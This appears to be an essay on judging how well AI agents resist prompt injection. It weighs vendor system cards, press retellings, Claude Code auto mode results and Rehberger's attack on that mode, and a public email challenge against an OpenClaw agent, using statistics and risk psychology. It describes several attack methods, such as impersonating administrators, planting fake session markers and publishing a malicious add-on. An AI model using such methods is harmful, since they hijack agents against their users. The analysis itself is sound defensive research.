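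The protections also differed. Astra had its safeguards on, while Fable 5.1 had its general classifiers but no filter for prompt injection. Gray Swan tested the public versions of the rival models in Anthropic's chart, and those versions may include their own filters. If they do, the chart understates Anthropic's lead.

### The vendor as a witness

A vendor has the best access to its own model. It can test the model before release and switch safeguards on and off. It can also build attackers that few outsiders could. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-Red with about as much computing power as some of its largest training runs of this kind.

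But the vendor also wants to sell the model, and it decides which tests to publish, when to retire them and which models to include, so it can make statements that are both accurate and flattering. Anthropic calls Fable 5.1 its "most robust Fable-class model" because it matched or beat Fable 5 in every test. In the coding test, attacks succeeded 9.26% of the time against Fable 5.1, 9.70% against Fable 5 and 0.3% against the earlier Sonnet 5, which is not in the Fable class.

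Anthropic printed all those figures in one table, though, and a company trying to hide the weakness would have left Sonnet 5 out. Anthropic also disclosed that Gray Swan had mislabelled results in earlier cards. Some runs of Claude 5 models marked "without thinking" had thinking turned on, because a default setting had changed. OpenAI published Gray Swan's 8.5% alongside its own 99.79%.

A lab that publishes more test results exposes itself to more criticism. In June 2026 VentureBeat compared the labs' disclosures and found that Anthropic had published injection results for four kinds of agent, OpenAI had published one score for one kind, and Google had published none for its Gemini 3 models. VentureBeat's headline was about Anthropic, whose browser agent had failed to resist 31% of attacks before safeguards were applied. A missing score isn't evidence that a model is safe, but it rarely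 makes the news. If readers criticise the most open lab for its results, the other labs have a reason to publish less.

Outside testers make a system card more credible, but the vendor still sets the terms of the testing. Anthropic now requires external testers to leave its blocking classifiers on, so Gray Swan can no longer test the newest Claude models without them. OpenAI hired four private companies to look for jailbreaks in Astra and told them which layer had blocked each attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which included how much of the model's ability remained after the jailbreak. This is some evidence that Astra resists jailbreaks, but it doesn't show that nobody could jailbreak it.

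### What a careful reader can believe

The Opus 4.5 card supports the belief that someone with 100 attempts, using attacks already proven on other models, would break well over half of a set of applications like Gray Swan's scenarios, and would do even better against the rival models in the chart. This belief is fairly specific about the attacker, the number of attempts and the comparison, though it could be wrong for a particular product.

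A company's chance of a breach also depends on how many attacks arrive, how good they are and what the agent has permission to do, so it can't be read from the 4.7% alone. Anthropic points out that attackers in its adaptive tests can practise on the exact scenarios and retry freely, whereas real attackers usually don't know the target system and risk detection with each attempt. The 63% therefore doesn't mean that 63% of real attackers would succeed.

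A vendor's report that attackers broke its model deserves more confidence than a report that they failed. Vendors would rather not admit to a successful attack, and the attack shows that a weakness exists. Failed attempts show only that those attacks didn't work under those conditions.

The Decoder suggested that Opus 5 "may have solved" prompt injection in browsers, based on its perfect score in Anthropic's browser test. That score depended on auto mode. With thinking on but without safeguards, attackers succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios within ten attempts. This second result is the better starting point for developers who connect Opus 5 to a browser using their own tools and no equivalent filters.

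## How claims change in social media, blogs and the press

Developers who never read a system card may still see its results in a post or a headline. Two episodes from 2026 show how a claim about resistance to attack can change before it reaches them. Almost all the figures people repeated were accurate, but the posts and headlines often left out the conditions under which those figures held.

### The Opus 5 claim, July 2026

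In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic spread the evidence on prompt injection over several pages. On page 72, it describes the IPI benchmark, including how its builders selected the attacks, and discloses that the Claude models ran without extra safeguards, while rival models may have had some. Page 73 gives the scores, including the 2.0% chance of a successful attack on Opus 5 within 15 attempts. The tests in which Claude Sonnet 5 did better are on pages 75 and 77. Anyone who copied only the paragraph of scores would leave out most of what a reader needs to interpret them.

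The IPI benchmark is a fixed set of known attacks, and directly below the scores Anthropic warns that such sets "can provide a false sense of security".

Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic calls Opus 5 "our most robust Opus-class model to date". Boris Cherny, who created the company's coding agent, Claude Code, left out "Opus-class" when he posted that it was "our least prompt injectable model yet". His broader claim is true on the IPI benchmark but not on the coding and browser tests. Cherny also made a claim about the model inside Anthropic's own products. He said the success rate of attacks "drops to ~0" when Anthropic combines the model with auto mode and with probes, which are filters that look for injected instructions.

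Willison quoted the first claim on 25 July without the second, but he pointed readers to page 73 so they could check it. In public notes on the launch, dsebastien kept both claims and added the caveat that "the number comes from the vendor." ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card*, a post on a product blog, also kept both, but gave the benchmark score as "2.0" without mentioning the 15 attempts. The single-attempt rate was 0.2%, so a reader who took 2.0 as that rate would think Opus 5 ten times easier to attack than it was.

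The Decoder's headline, "may have solved", made a stronger claim than its article, which mentioned both auto mode and Sonnet 5's better result. The article compared a per-scenario rate of zero, measured over 129 scenarios, with a per-attempt rate of 3.7%, though the comparable per-scenario rate was 8.5%.

On 31 July Schneier copied the whole paragraph of scores into his blog. His readers could see how many attempts the attackers had, but not where the attacks came from or whether safeguards were on. He drew a suitably limited conclusion, that blocking is improving in specific cases. The replies mostly debated whether prevention is impossible in general and hardly touched on how the test worked. One reader, KC, had looked at the card and welcomed Anthropic's two layers of protection.

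| Where the claim appeared | Number of attempts | Selection of attacks | Safeguards on or off | Sonnet 5's better results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| Cherny's post | lost | lost | partly kept | lost |
| Willison's quotation | lost | lost | lost | lost |
| ClawSouls | lost | lost | partly kept | lost |
| The Decoder | partly kept | lost | kept | kept |
| Schneier | kept | lost | lost | lost |

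How the attacks were selected was the only condition that every retelling left out. It matters most to anyone worried about an attacker who studies Opus 5 itself.

### Auto mode, March to August 2026

Anthropic released auto mode for Claude Code on 24 March, as an alternative to approving commands one by one or turning the checks off. Probes scan what the agent reads and add a warning to anything that looks like an injected instruction. A second model, the classifier, evaluates the riskier actions before they run. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the web pages or files the agent has read, so hostile text in them cannot influence it directly.

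Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), published a day later, reported that the classifier had let through 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions. Anthropic called this "the honest number", but with so few cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic had tuned the classifier to catch overeager behaviour and honest mistakes, and none of the three tests it reported measured resistance to prompt injection. It also warned that auto mode could not simply replace careful human review on high-stakes systems.

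Anthropic's staff sounded more confident by July, when Willison hosted the conference session transcribed in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (2026). Cat Wu of Anthropic told him that outside testers had tried to trick Claude Code and that her team had "mitigated every single issue that they found". In her next sentence she made a much larger claim, that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". When Willison called that a big claim, she said that auto mode "doesn't catch 100% of things", but that the risks from injection and data theft were far lower than with an average human reviewer.

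Even careful writers can drop caveats when they quote someone. When Willison quoted her on his blog in August, he replaced the remark about 100% with an ellipsis. He had published the full transcript himself and was sceptical of Anthropic's claims in the same post, so he was hardly trying to mislead anyone.

On 7 August Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default on several plans a week later, and published test results to support the change. It had commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 injection scenarios ten times each. With auto mode on, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Opus 5, and the result was the same for Claude Fable 5 and Sonnet 5.

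The same article contained less flattering results. Another outside tester, Apollo Research, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. In the study with 1,053 paid testers, auto mode would have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode "does not eliminate risk".

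Anthropic's staff promoted the 0.00% figure. Cherny posted a chart showing it, and his colleague Thariq Shihipar wrote that Anthropic should have called the article "defeating the lethal trifecta". "Lethal trifecta" is Willison's name for an agent that has private data, reads untrusted text and can send information out.

### What 0 out of 720 can show

If all 720 attempts were independent, the rule of three would give an upper bound on the success rate of 3/720, or about 0.4%. But ten runs of the same scenario are likely to have similar results. If they always succeed or fail together, Trajectory Labs effectively ran 72 trials, and the bound is 3/72, or about 4%. The right figure is probably between the two. For example, a mild correlation of 0.1 within each scenario gives about 379 effective trials and a bound of 0.8%.

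All three bounds apply only to attacks like the ones in the test, which were optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. These attacks were strong enough to succeed 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, with full access, and 5.83% of the time with Codex's automatic review switched on.

However, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against the latest Claude models, even without auto mode. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts. The test is therefore good evidence that these models resist this set of attacks, but it barely measures how much protection auto mode adds.

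### Rehberger's 80%

On 26 August the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who blogs as wunderwuzzi, published *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026). He had asked Claude Code to summarise a web page he controlled, and in most runs his code ended up running on the computer. In a few runs Claude detected the intrusion and tried to stop the hostile program, but auto mode blocked the attempt.

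Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* gives the counts behind Rehberger's reported success rate of 60% to 80%. Rehberger ran three versions of the attack five times each, and they succeeded three, three and four times. The 80% therefore comes from four successes in five runs, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 28% to 99%.

Writers separated this figure from its conditions as quickly as they had the zero. Willison described an attack that Rehberger "claims works 80% of the time". The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* opened with "up to 80%" and gave the number of runs much further down. Rehberger had called the results representative of a motivated attack "but not comprehensive".

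Crosley points out that the 0% and the successful attack are both real results. Trajectory Labs measured how often a fixed set of attacks worked, while Rehberger measured how often attacks built for this target worked once he had finished them. Pooling the two would give ten successes in 735 attempts, or 1.4%, which would not describe either kind of attacker.

A reader on the forum Lobste.rs objected that this was not a classic prompt injection, because Claude never followed malicious instructions from the website. Willison agreed on 30 August and called it a "confused environment attack". In a Hacker News thread started by the user Recursing, one commenter compared the attack to a trojan, and another argued that it would work equally well if a person approved each step. A third replied that auto mode gives people a false sense of security, so they don't use the sandbox that would have contained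 the damage.

The objection is a good defence of the narrow claim that injections rarely succeed against Opus 5 in auto mode, but not of the broader belief that Claude Code can safely read web pages unattended. An attacker's code running on a developer's computer does the same harm whatever the attack is called.

The Next Web quotes Rehberger's paraphrase of Anthropic's reply, which was that auto mode exists for convenience and that its classifier makes a best effort but cannot guarantee security. That is closer to the cautious launch post than to the August publicity. Rehberger thought the reply and the 0.00% figure sent mixed messages. Crosley thinks they are compatible, but also thinks nobody should have marketed the figure as a property of the product. In early September Anthropic narrowed what auto mode approves without asking, though its release notes do not indicate whether the change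 would stop Rehberger's attack.

### How one observer changed his mind

Willison's posts show how a well-informed observer responded to this evidence over time. In *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), written on launch day, he was "unconvinced" by protections that rely on AI, because they do not behave the same way every time. He preferred a sandbox with fixed rules about files and network connections.

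On 26 June, after about 2,000 people had failed to extract a secret from an email assistant, Willison wrote that the labs' training seemed to be making injection much harder. He still advised against using a model where an injection could do irreversible damage. By the July conference session he had been using auto mode by default for about three weeks. He had started before seeing the test results, and he admitted that he didn't understand the mode well enough to know how safe it was.

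Willison did not conclude from the 720 failed attempts that Anthropic had solved the problem. In his post of 8 August, he described a possible attack using a malicious software package and said he did not see how any version of auto mode could stop it. Rehberger published a broadly similar attack 18 days later, in which the harm also came from code that seemed to be an ordinary part of the task. Willison then endorsed Rehberger's advice to rely on a sandbox.

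Willison became more confident that models were harder to inject and accepted that auto mode was better than constant manual approval. He still believed just as firmly that agents need a sandbox, because making attacks succeed less often does not limit the damage when one works. A developer with only one overall level of trust in Claude Code would have had to raise it in early August and lower it three weeks later.

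Willison's record is less useful for judging his calibration. In his August post, he repeats his prediction of "a challenger disaster for coding agents security" in 2026, a reference to the space shuttle, but gives no probability.

### Counting the same test five times

Suppose a developer thinks a new model is equally likely to be strong or weak against injection, so the odds are 1:1. The system card then reports a good score, which the developer judges to be four times as likely if the model is strong as if it is weak. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by that ratio:

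1:1 × 4 = 4:1, or a probability of 80%.

Now suppose the developer never opens the card but reads five posts about it, and treats each one as separate evidence with a ratio of 4. The odds become

4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024 to 1, or 99.9%.

But all five authors were repeating the same score. Once the card was out, they would have written the same posts whether the model was strong or weak, so every post after the first has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should leave the odds at 4:1. By double counting, the developer estimates the chance of being wrong at about one in a thousand, when it should be one in five.

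A post adds evidence if its author has done independent work. A new test with a likelihood ratio of 3 would raise the odds from 4:1 to 12:1, a probability of about 92%. Anthropic's browser test and the Trajectory Labs test overlap only in part. They used different attacks, so together they provide more evidence than either alone. But Anthropic paid for both and chose to publish them, so they provide less than two tests from unconnected sources would.

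Repeated reports of the same successful attack should also be counted only once as evidence. Readers could learn of Rehberger's attack from his blog, The Register, The Next Web, Willison, Crosley or Hacker News, but all six sources relied on the same 15 runs.

### Following others and hearing things repeatedly

A group can reach the wrong conclusion even if each member reasons correctly. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992). In their model, people choose one after another. Each has a private clue about the right choice and sees what earlier people chose, but not their clues.

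Suppose the first two developers adopt a tool, and the third has a clue that it is unsafe. The two earlier choices outweigh that one clue, so the third developer adopts it too. The fourth developer learns nothing new from this choice and is in the same position as the third, as is everyone after that. If each clue is right 70% of the time, and people toss a coin when the evidence is balanced, even a very large group settles on the wrong choice about 25% of the time. That is only a little better than a single person relying on one clue, who would be wrong 30% of the time.

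Something similar could happen with auto mode. A team that hijacked its own agent in a test might discount the result because so many others trust the feature. If it then said nothing, the next team would see another satisfied user and never hear about the test. The number of users became even weaker evidence after 14 August, because many people were in auto mode without choosing it. The model fits the Opus 5 posts less well, since most of the people who wrote them do not seem to have had test results of their own to set aside.

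Cascades in the model are also fragile, because they depend on the clues of the first few people. A public counterexample such as Rehberger's could therefore change many minds at once, even though it has only 15 runs.

Repetition can also affect belief without any reasoning about what other people know. In *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity* (1977), the psychologists Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino asked students three times, at two-week intervals, to rate how likely 60 plausible statements were to be true. Some statements appeared every time. Ratings rose for the repeated statements, whether true or false, but not for the others. The statements were about facts few students would have known, so the effect may be weaker for developers judging claims in their own field. Still, someone who keeps seeing Opus 5 called the "least prompt injectable" model may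 find the claim more believable without learning anything new about it.

### Why successful attacks get more attention

Publicity can also make models look weaker than they are. A researcher usually has more to write about after breaking a famous product than after trying for a week and failing. Between late June and mid-September 2026, Willison covered at least four successful attacks by outsiders on products from large AI companies. He covered one prominent failure, the email challenge, and called its result surprising.

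Developers can infer little about how hard a model is to attack from a single published success. Suppose 200 researchers each spend a week on a model, and each has a 1% chance of breaking it if it is strong and a 10% chance if it is weak. The probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^200, or 87%, for a strong model and almost 100% for a weak one. A developer who initially thought the model equally likely to be strong or weak should therefore put the chance that it is weak at only about 54% after hearing that someone broke it.

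The number of successes would be far more informative, since about two attacks should succeed against the strong model and about 20 against the weak one. But readers can use that number only if they know how many people tried, which is seldom public outside organised contests. One success does disprove the claim that nobody can break the model.

News of an attack can also outlast the weakness behind it. In July Ayush Paul showed that a web page could trick Claude's chat assistant into revealing a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since fixed that weakness, so a developer who remembers the attack but missed the fix will be too pessimistic. Other weaknesses last longer. Microsoft had 144 days' notice of an attack that spreads through Word documents, and when Willison wrote about it, there was still no defence against that whole class of attack.

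Some successful attacks never become public. Morley, a commenter on Schneier's post, wondered how many jailbreaks people had discovered without telling the companies. Criminals have good reason to keep a working attack secret, because companies can't fix weaknesses they don't know about. Leaving these attacks out of the public record makes models look stronger than they are, though the record also omits many of researchers' failed attacks, which makes models look weaker.

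## What developers infer from their own tests and from months without an incident

Developers who trust neither vendors nor bloggers can attack the application themselves, or use it for a few months and see whether anything goes wrong. They may find no problems with either method, and they can easily conclude too much from that.

### The email challenge

The best-documented home-made test is a challenge that the developer Fernando Irarrázaval ran in February 2026. He used OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model act as a personal assistant, to set up an agent called Fiu with access to a file of secrets. He then published Fiu's email address and offered a prize to anyone who could make the agent reveal the file.

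*What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026) reports 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders in the first three days. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) gives final figures of about 2,000 people and 6,000 attempts, none of which obtained the secret.

Fiu ran on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, with about 15 lines of security instructions. These told it never to reveal the file, and never to run code, change its own files or send data elsewhere because an email sender asked it to. Senders posed as an OpenClaw administrator, as auditors with a 24-hour deadline and as Fiu's future self. One person sent 20 variations in four minutes.

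If the 6,000 attempts had been independent, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the success rate at 3/6,000, or 0.05%. That is a tenth of the rate Gray Swan's Arena measured for Claude Opus 4.5, the model's previous version. The challenge does not justify such a low bound, for several reasons.

### Why 6,000 failures prove less than they seem to

Fiu read its emails in batches. When hentrep (2026) posted *HackMyClaw* on the forum Hacker News, the reader jimrandomh pointed out that batching made subtle attacks easier to spot. A disguised request for the secrets file looks much more suspicious among twenty blunt ones. Irarrázaval, who posts there as cuchoi, agreed that this "affects the exercise". He said he might one day test each email on a fresh assistant, but that this would cost more.

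Fiu also kept notes between emails, and around the 500th it wrote that the volume suggested "a coordinated security exercise". It began skipping messages as probable attacks, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. When someone sent a screenshot to congratulate it on reaching the top of Hacker News, Fiu replied that the compliment could be an attempt to build rapport before asking for sensitive information. Irarrázaval conceded that the exercise was "not fully realistic" because hundreds of suspicious emails probably made the agent more cautious. A real attacker's email would usually arrive among invoices and newsletters.

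Batches can also help attackers. Another reader, mpeg, had won a similar contest against older models by planting fake markers that made it look as if a new user's session had begun, with other people's attacks on either side. Batching may therefore have favoured the defence less than jimrandomh thought, but it certainly made the attempts less independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Fiu read 200 batches of 30 emails. If the emails in each batch always succeeded or failed together, the 6,000 emails amount to only 200 trials, and the bound rises from 0.05% to 1.5%.

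Irarrázaval saw mainly one-shot attempts, and he thinks someone who exchanged 20 emails with the agent would be more dangerous than someone who sent 20 variations at once. Few people had the chance to hold such an exchange, because Fiu had instructions not to reply without his approval and replying to everyone would have been too expensive. He defended the approval rule as realistic, since most OpenClaw assistants would run that way. But a serious attacker could install the same software and model and practise in private, which few people would do for a small prize.

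Attackers have an easier job when they can see the model's replies. TCM Security's *What Happened When We Invited Hackers to Break our AI Chatbot* describes a contest to extract a secret code from a chatbot that answered every message. Contestants submitted 195,411 prompts, and some succeeded within a few prompts while others took hours. The two contests differed in too many ways to show how much the replies mattered, but because some successful attacks took hours, a developer who stops testing after half an hour could miss attacks that work.

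The challenge also tested only attacks sent by email. 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* reports a different kind of attack on the same software, then called Moltbot. The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly published an add-on called "What Would Elon Do" and used a script to add 4,000 fake downloads, so that it looked popular and safe. When people used it, it displayed a harmless message telling them they had been hacked. A malicious add-on could have gained access to whatever the agent could see.

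Finally, all 6,000 emails had the same goal, so the challenge amounts to a single scenario. Opus 4.5 resisted the attacks in most of the Arena's scenarios, so it is unsurprising that no attack succeeds in one scenario, even if attackers can break the model in others.

### What the challenge does show

The result is still good evidence against the belief that anyone who can email an agent can hijack it. Thousands of attempts, many of them inventive, failed against a leading model that had been given a few plain instructions.

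The reason for this result is less clear. Irarrázaval suspects it was the model, and says he would test weaker ones if he repeated the exercise. Without that comparison, nobody can separate the model's effect from the effects of the instructions and the suspicious batches. One anecdote in hentrep's thread supports Irarrázaval's guess. A user had let friends talk to an OpenClaw agent running on Kimi K2.5. The agent had instructions to keep its secrets, but it revealed them without being attacked, because it mixed up the people it was talking to.

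The challenge also did not measure whether Fiu remained useful. An assistant that ignored every email would have had the same perfect record. Irarrázaval suggested that the lesson might be to make agents assume they are under attack. Another reader objected that an attacker could exploit this by telling a company's customer-service agent that it was undergoing a security test and should treat later requests as bogus. The agent might then turn away real customers.

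### What twenty attempts can tell a developer

Few developers can attract 2,000 attackers. A developer might instead spend an afternoon writing 20 attacks on an application and see all of them fail. The table gives the chance that every attack fails, in this test and in longer ones, at three true attack success rates. The first two are the highest and lowest rates in the Arena, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4.5 respectively, and the third is the bound from the email challenge.

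| True success rate | All 20 attempts fail | All 100 fail | All 1,000 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5% | 17% | 0.01% | almost never |
| 0.5% | 90% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.05% | 99% | 95% | 61% |

Twenty failed attacks in a row are useful evidence against the highest rate. If the developer initially thought 8.5% and 0.5% equally likely, the odds are now about 5 to 1 in favour of 0.5%. But the same result barely distinguishes 0.5% from 0.05%, because 20 attacks would probably all fail at either rate. Even odds between those two would shift only to about 1.1 to 1 in favour of 0.05%. The developer would need about 370 failed attacks in a row to distinguish them as well as 20 distinguish 8.5% from 0.5%.

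The difference matters when an application faces persistent attackers. With 500 independent attempts, an attacker would get through at least once 92% of the time if the success rate per attempt is 0.5%, but only 22% of the time if it is 0.05%. A developer who tried and failed to break an application may have been testing one with either rate.

A single success can also mislead developers, by making attacks seem to work more often than they do. If the true success rate against an application is 0.5%, about one in ten developers who try 20 attacks will still see at least one success, which suggests a rate of at least 5%. The success proves that the weakness exists and is worth fixing, but it is a poor estimate of how often attacks work.

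These calculations assume that the 20 attacks are as good as those the application will face. Attacks copied from the web usually aren't, since labs can find them too and train their models to resist them. If each attack succeeds only 1% of the time, as some fixed attacks did in *The Attacker Moves Second*, there is an 82% chance that all 20 will fail. The developer could easily approve a defence that, like those in that study, offers almost no protection against an attacker who adapts to it.

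Copied attacks are still worth running because they take little effort, and a success shows the developer that anyone who finds the attack online could use it against the application.

### Rare events learned from experience

Developers get most of their experience of a model from using it rather than attacking it. Psychologists have studied how people judge rare events from this kind of experience.

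In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004), 100 students chose between pairs of gambles. Half read the odds. The other half pressed two unlabelled buttons as often as they liked, seeing a sample outcome each time, before choosing one to play for real money.

In one problem, the students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10% chance of losing 32, which is a slightly larger loss on average. Of those who read the odds, 64% chose the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who learned by pressing buttons. A developer faces a similar choice between the small, certain cost of a precaution, such as running an agent in a sandbox, and a small chance of an expensive breach.

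Much of the difference came from small samples. The median student pressed the buttons 15 times per problem, and across the six problems the rare event appeared less often than its true probability implied in 78% of samples. In the problem with the 32-point loss, all 12 students who had seen the loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with six of the other 13. Recent outcomes also mattered more than early ones, as the second half of a student's sample predicted 75% of final choices and the first half 59%.

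Researchers disagree about what this result means for human judgement. According to Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, Fox and Hadar attributed it to sampling error, arguing that the students responded sensibly to what they saw but had seen too little. If so, telling developers the true rate should correct their beliefs. Later experiments suggest that this may not be enough. At first, people who knew that a gamble carried a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20 points preferred a certain loss of 1, but they switched to the gamble within five rounds of playing and seeing the results.

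Sampling error alone could mislead many developers. Suppose one session in 500 contains an injection that does noticeable damage, and 100 developers each run 200 sessions. About 67 of them will see no damage, and if they compare experiences, most will agree that the agent is safe.

The experiments differ from a developer's work in important ways. The students played for a few cents a point, and the events that counted as rare had a 2.5% to 20% chance of happening. The students also saw the outcome of every press, whereas a developer may never learn that an attack succeeded. Developers also read about attacks. The students who read the odds chose as if rare events were more likely than they were, so news reports may make developers too cautious.

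Hertwig and colleagues suggest that a similar split explains some disagreements between doctors and parents about vaccines. Both may know the published rate of side effects, but the doctor has also vaccinated many children without seeing a serious side effect. Two developers who have read the same system card could disagree for the same reason, if one has used the model for six months without an incident and the other has just read about a hijacked agent.

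### Near misses

Sometimes an attack partly succeeds but luck prevents the damage, as when a hijacked agent sends an attacker the wrong file. Research on near misses suggests that such an event can make a developer less worried, though it should make them more so.

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success. In further experiments, people who knew about a near miss chose riskier options than people who did not.

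Those people felt safer, but they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Stated probabilities may therefore be a poor measure of what developers believe. A developer might correctly say that there is a 5% chance of a breach this year and still grant permissions that would make sense only if the chance were far lower.

Near misses seem to make experts less cautious too. *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2011) reports later work by Dillon, Tinsley and colleagues on hurricanes and flooding, in which both risk professionals and members of the public took fewer precautions after a near miss. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) quotes a paper by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin which found that the effect depends on how people interpret the near miss. People took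 more risks when they saw it as a disaster that did not occur, and fewer when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened.

The evidence from computer security is mixed. Rosoff, Cui and John (2013), in *Heuristics and biases in cyber security dilemmas*, found that people who had experienced a near miss chose safer responses when the experimenters described the options in terms of gains. Jalali (2017), in *Decision-Making and Biases in Cybersecurity Capability Development*, analysed 1,479 runs of a simulation game about building defences. Experienced professionals understood the delays involved no better than novices, but were better at learning to act before an attack. Players can restart a game and see what happens, but few development teams can do the same.

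Near misses are also harder to define in security than with hurricanes. *Close Calls in Cyberspace*, by van Steen, Wolbers and Del-Real, includes attacks that were stopped just in time, and distinguishes those stopped by a person from those stopped by a system. By that definition, it is a near miss when a permission check blocks a hijacked agent from sending a file. The log entry is proof that the check worked once, but also that the model's own resistance failed and that one layer of defence was left. The developer may instead take it as proof that the application is secure.

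### Normalization of deviance

Groups, like individuals, can grow used to a risk when nothing goes wrong. The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986. Engineers had found unexpected erosion in the rubber seals of the booster rockets after earlier flights, but the shuttle had come back safely each time, and NASA gradually came to treat the erosion as an acceptable risk. The 24 successful flights before the disaster were weak evidence of safety. Even if they had been independent trials under identical conditions, they would have been compatible with a failure rate of up to 12%.

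Johann Rehberger, who later broke Claude Code's auto mode, applied the idea to AI in Embrace The Red's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. He argues that companies let agents take important actions based on output the companies know is unreliable. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so the companies relax or drop human oversight. In his words, they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

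Rehberger supports this with examples and an analogy, but does not measure whether particular teams became less careful over time. He notes, for example, that vendors sell agents while warning customers that the agents might compromise their systems. Luu (2015), in *Normalization of deviance*, describes similar drift in software companies well before current agents existed, but relies on anecdotes from his own career. In Anthropic's study of paid testers, refusals fell over the course of a session, which is also consistent with such drift, though fatigue could explain it.

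The analogy is weakest when the danger is invisible. NASA's engineers could inspect the damaged seals after a flight and explained away the warning, but a team whose agent has obeyed a hidden instruction may get no warning. The term also implies that a standard existed, so it fits a team that once required a sandbox and then stopped requiring it, but not one that never considered the risk.

Relaxing a rule is not always a sign of drift. Willison (2025) repeated Rehberger's warning in December 2025, but by July 2026 he was using auto mode by default. He may have drifted, or he may have responded sensibly to models that had become harder to attack. A team in his position can ask what has changed since it set the rule. A better result on a relevant test is a reason to relax the rule, but another month without an incident may not be.

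### When a quiet record counts as evidence

Months without an incident are evidence of resistance only if attacks occurred and the developer would have noticed a success. Let n be the number of attacks that reached the agent, p the chance that each one succeeds and d the chance that the developer notices a success. If the attacks are independent, the chance of a record with no known incidents is

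(1 − p × d)^n.

Usually only a small fraction of what an agent reads contains an attack. Suppose an email assistant has processed 10,000 messages in six months, 30 of them contained an injection, and the developer has noticed no successful attack. Counting every message as a trial puts the upper bound on p at 0.03%. The correct n is 30, which gives a bound of 9.5% if the developer would notice every success. The bound rises to 19% if they would notice only half, and to 95% if they would notice one in ten, in which case six months without an incident rules out almost no value of p.

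Many successful attacks would be hard to notice. The Arena showed that attackers can hijack an agent without leaving a trace in its reply, and the agent's action may also look normal. Harsh Verma, an engineer at Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, observes that "valid actions can produce malicious outcomes". For example, if an assistant forwards invoices every day, the log entry for one sent to a thief looks much the same as the others.

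By this standard, the email challenge was much better evidence than ordinary use, despite its flaws. Attacks certainly occurred, and the prize gave anyone who obtained the secret a reason to say so, whereas a real thief would have kept quiet.

Most developers do not know n either. In the Hacker News thread about the challenge, michaelcampbell described a server he had run for 15 years on a non-standard port, where automated scans are less likely to find it. He had seen no attempts to break in. His point was that possible attacks are not always probable, which is fair. A record without incidents is some evidence of how often attacks occur under present conditions, and a developer with an obscure application may reasonably worry less than one with a famous product.

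But with no attacks, n is zero, and 15 years without an incident provide no evidence about whether the server's defences would hold. Conditions can also change quickly. Fiu received 4,000 emails within three days of its address appearing on Hacker News.

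## How to form and check a better-calibrated belief

Contest results, system cards and a developer's own tests are each weak evidence about a particular product, but a developer can combine them into one estimate and check it later. In the earlier example, the email assistant's developer gave an 80% chance that a paid tester, with 50 tries at each of 20 scenarios, would get the assistant to forward a dummy invoice in at most two scenarios. That prediction is specific enough to test, but the 80% was a guess.

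### A starting rate

A contest that included the same family of models is the best starting point, because family predicts resistance better than age or capability does. If the assistant runs on a recent Claude model, one such contest is Gray Swan's Arena, where attacks on the three Claude models succeeded between 0.5% and 1.3% of the time. Dziemian and colleagues report that attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.6% of the time when the agent called tools, as an email assistant does, and 1.1% when it operated a graphical interface.

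The developer then adjusts for the ways in which the forecast differs from the contest:

- **Concealment.** A forwarded invoice does harm whether or not the agent's reply hides it, and without the Arena's concealment requirement the rate for Opus 4.5 was roughly 2%.
- **Safeguards.** The Arena ran without filters, and the assistant has one. Anthropic's improved safeguards cut attacks on Opus 4.5's browser extension from 8.0% to 1.4%. They did less for Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface, where VentureBeat reports that the chance of a breach within 200 attempts fell only from 78.6% to 57.1%. The developer hasn't measured their own filter, so they assume that it halves the rate, to 1%.
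- **Attacker knowledge.** The tester will have read the system prompt and will know about as much as an Arena participant did, so the rate stays at 1%. For a stranger who has to guess how the assistant works, it should be lower.
- **Model version.** Newer Claude models have usually done better than older ones, but not on every test, so the developer makes no allowance for this.

Someone else could reasonably end up at 0.5% or 3%. Writing the steps down at least shows a colleague which one to dispute.

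### Updating on tests

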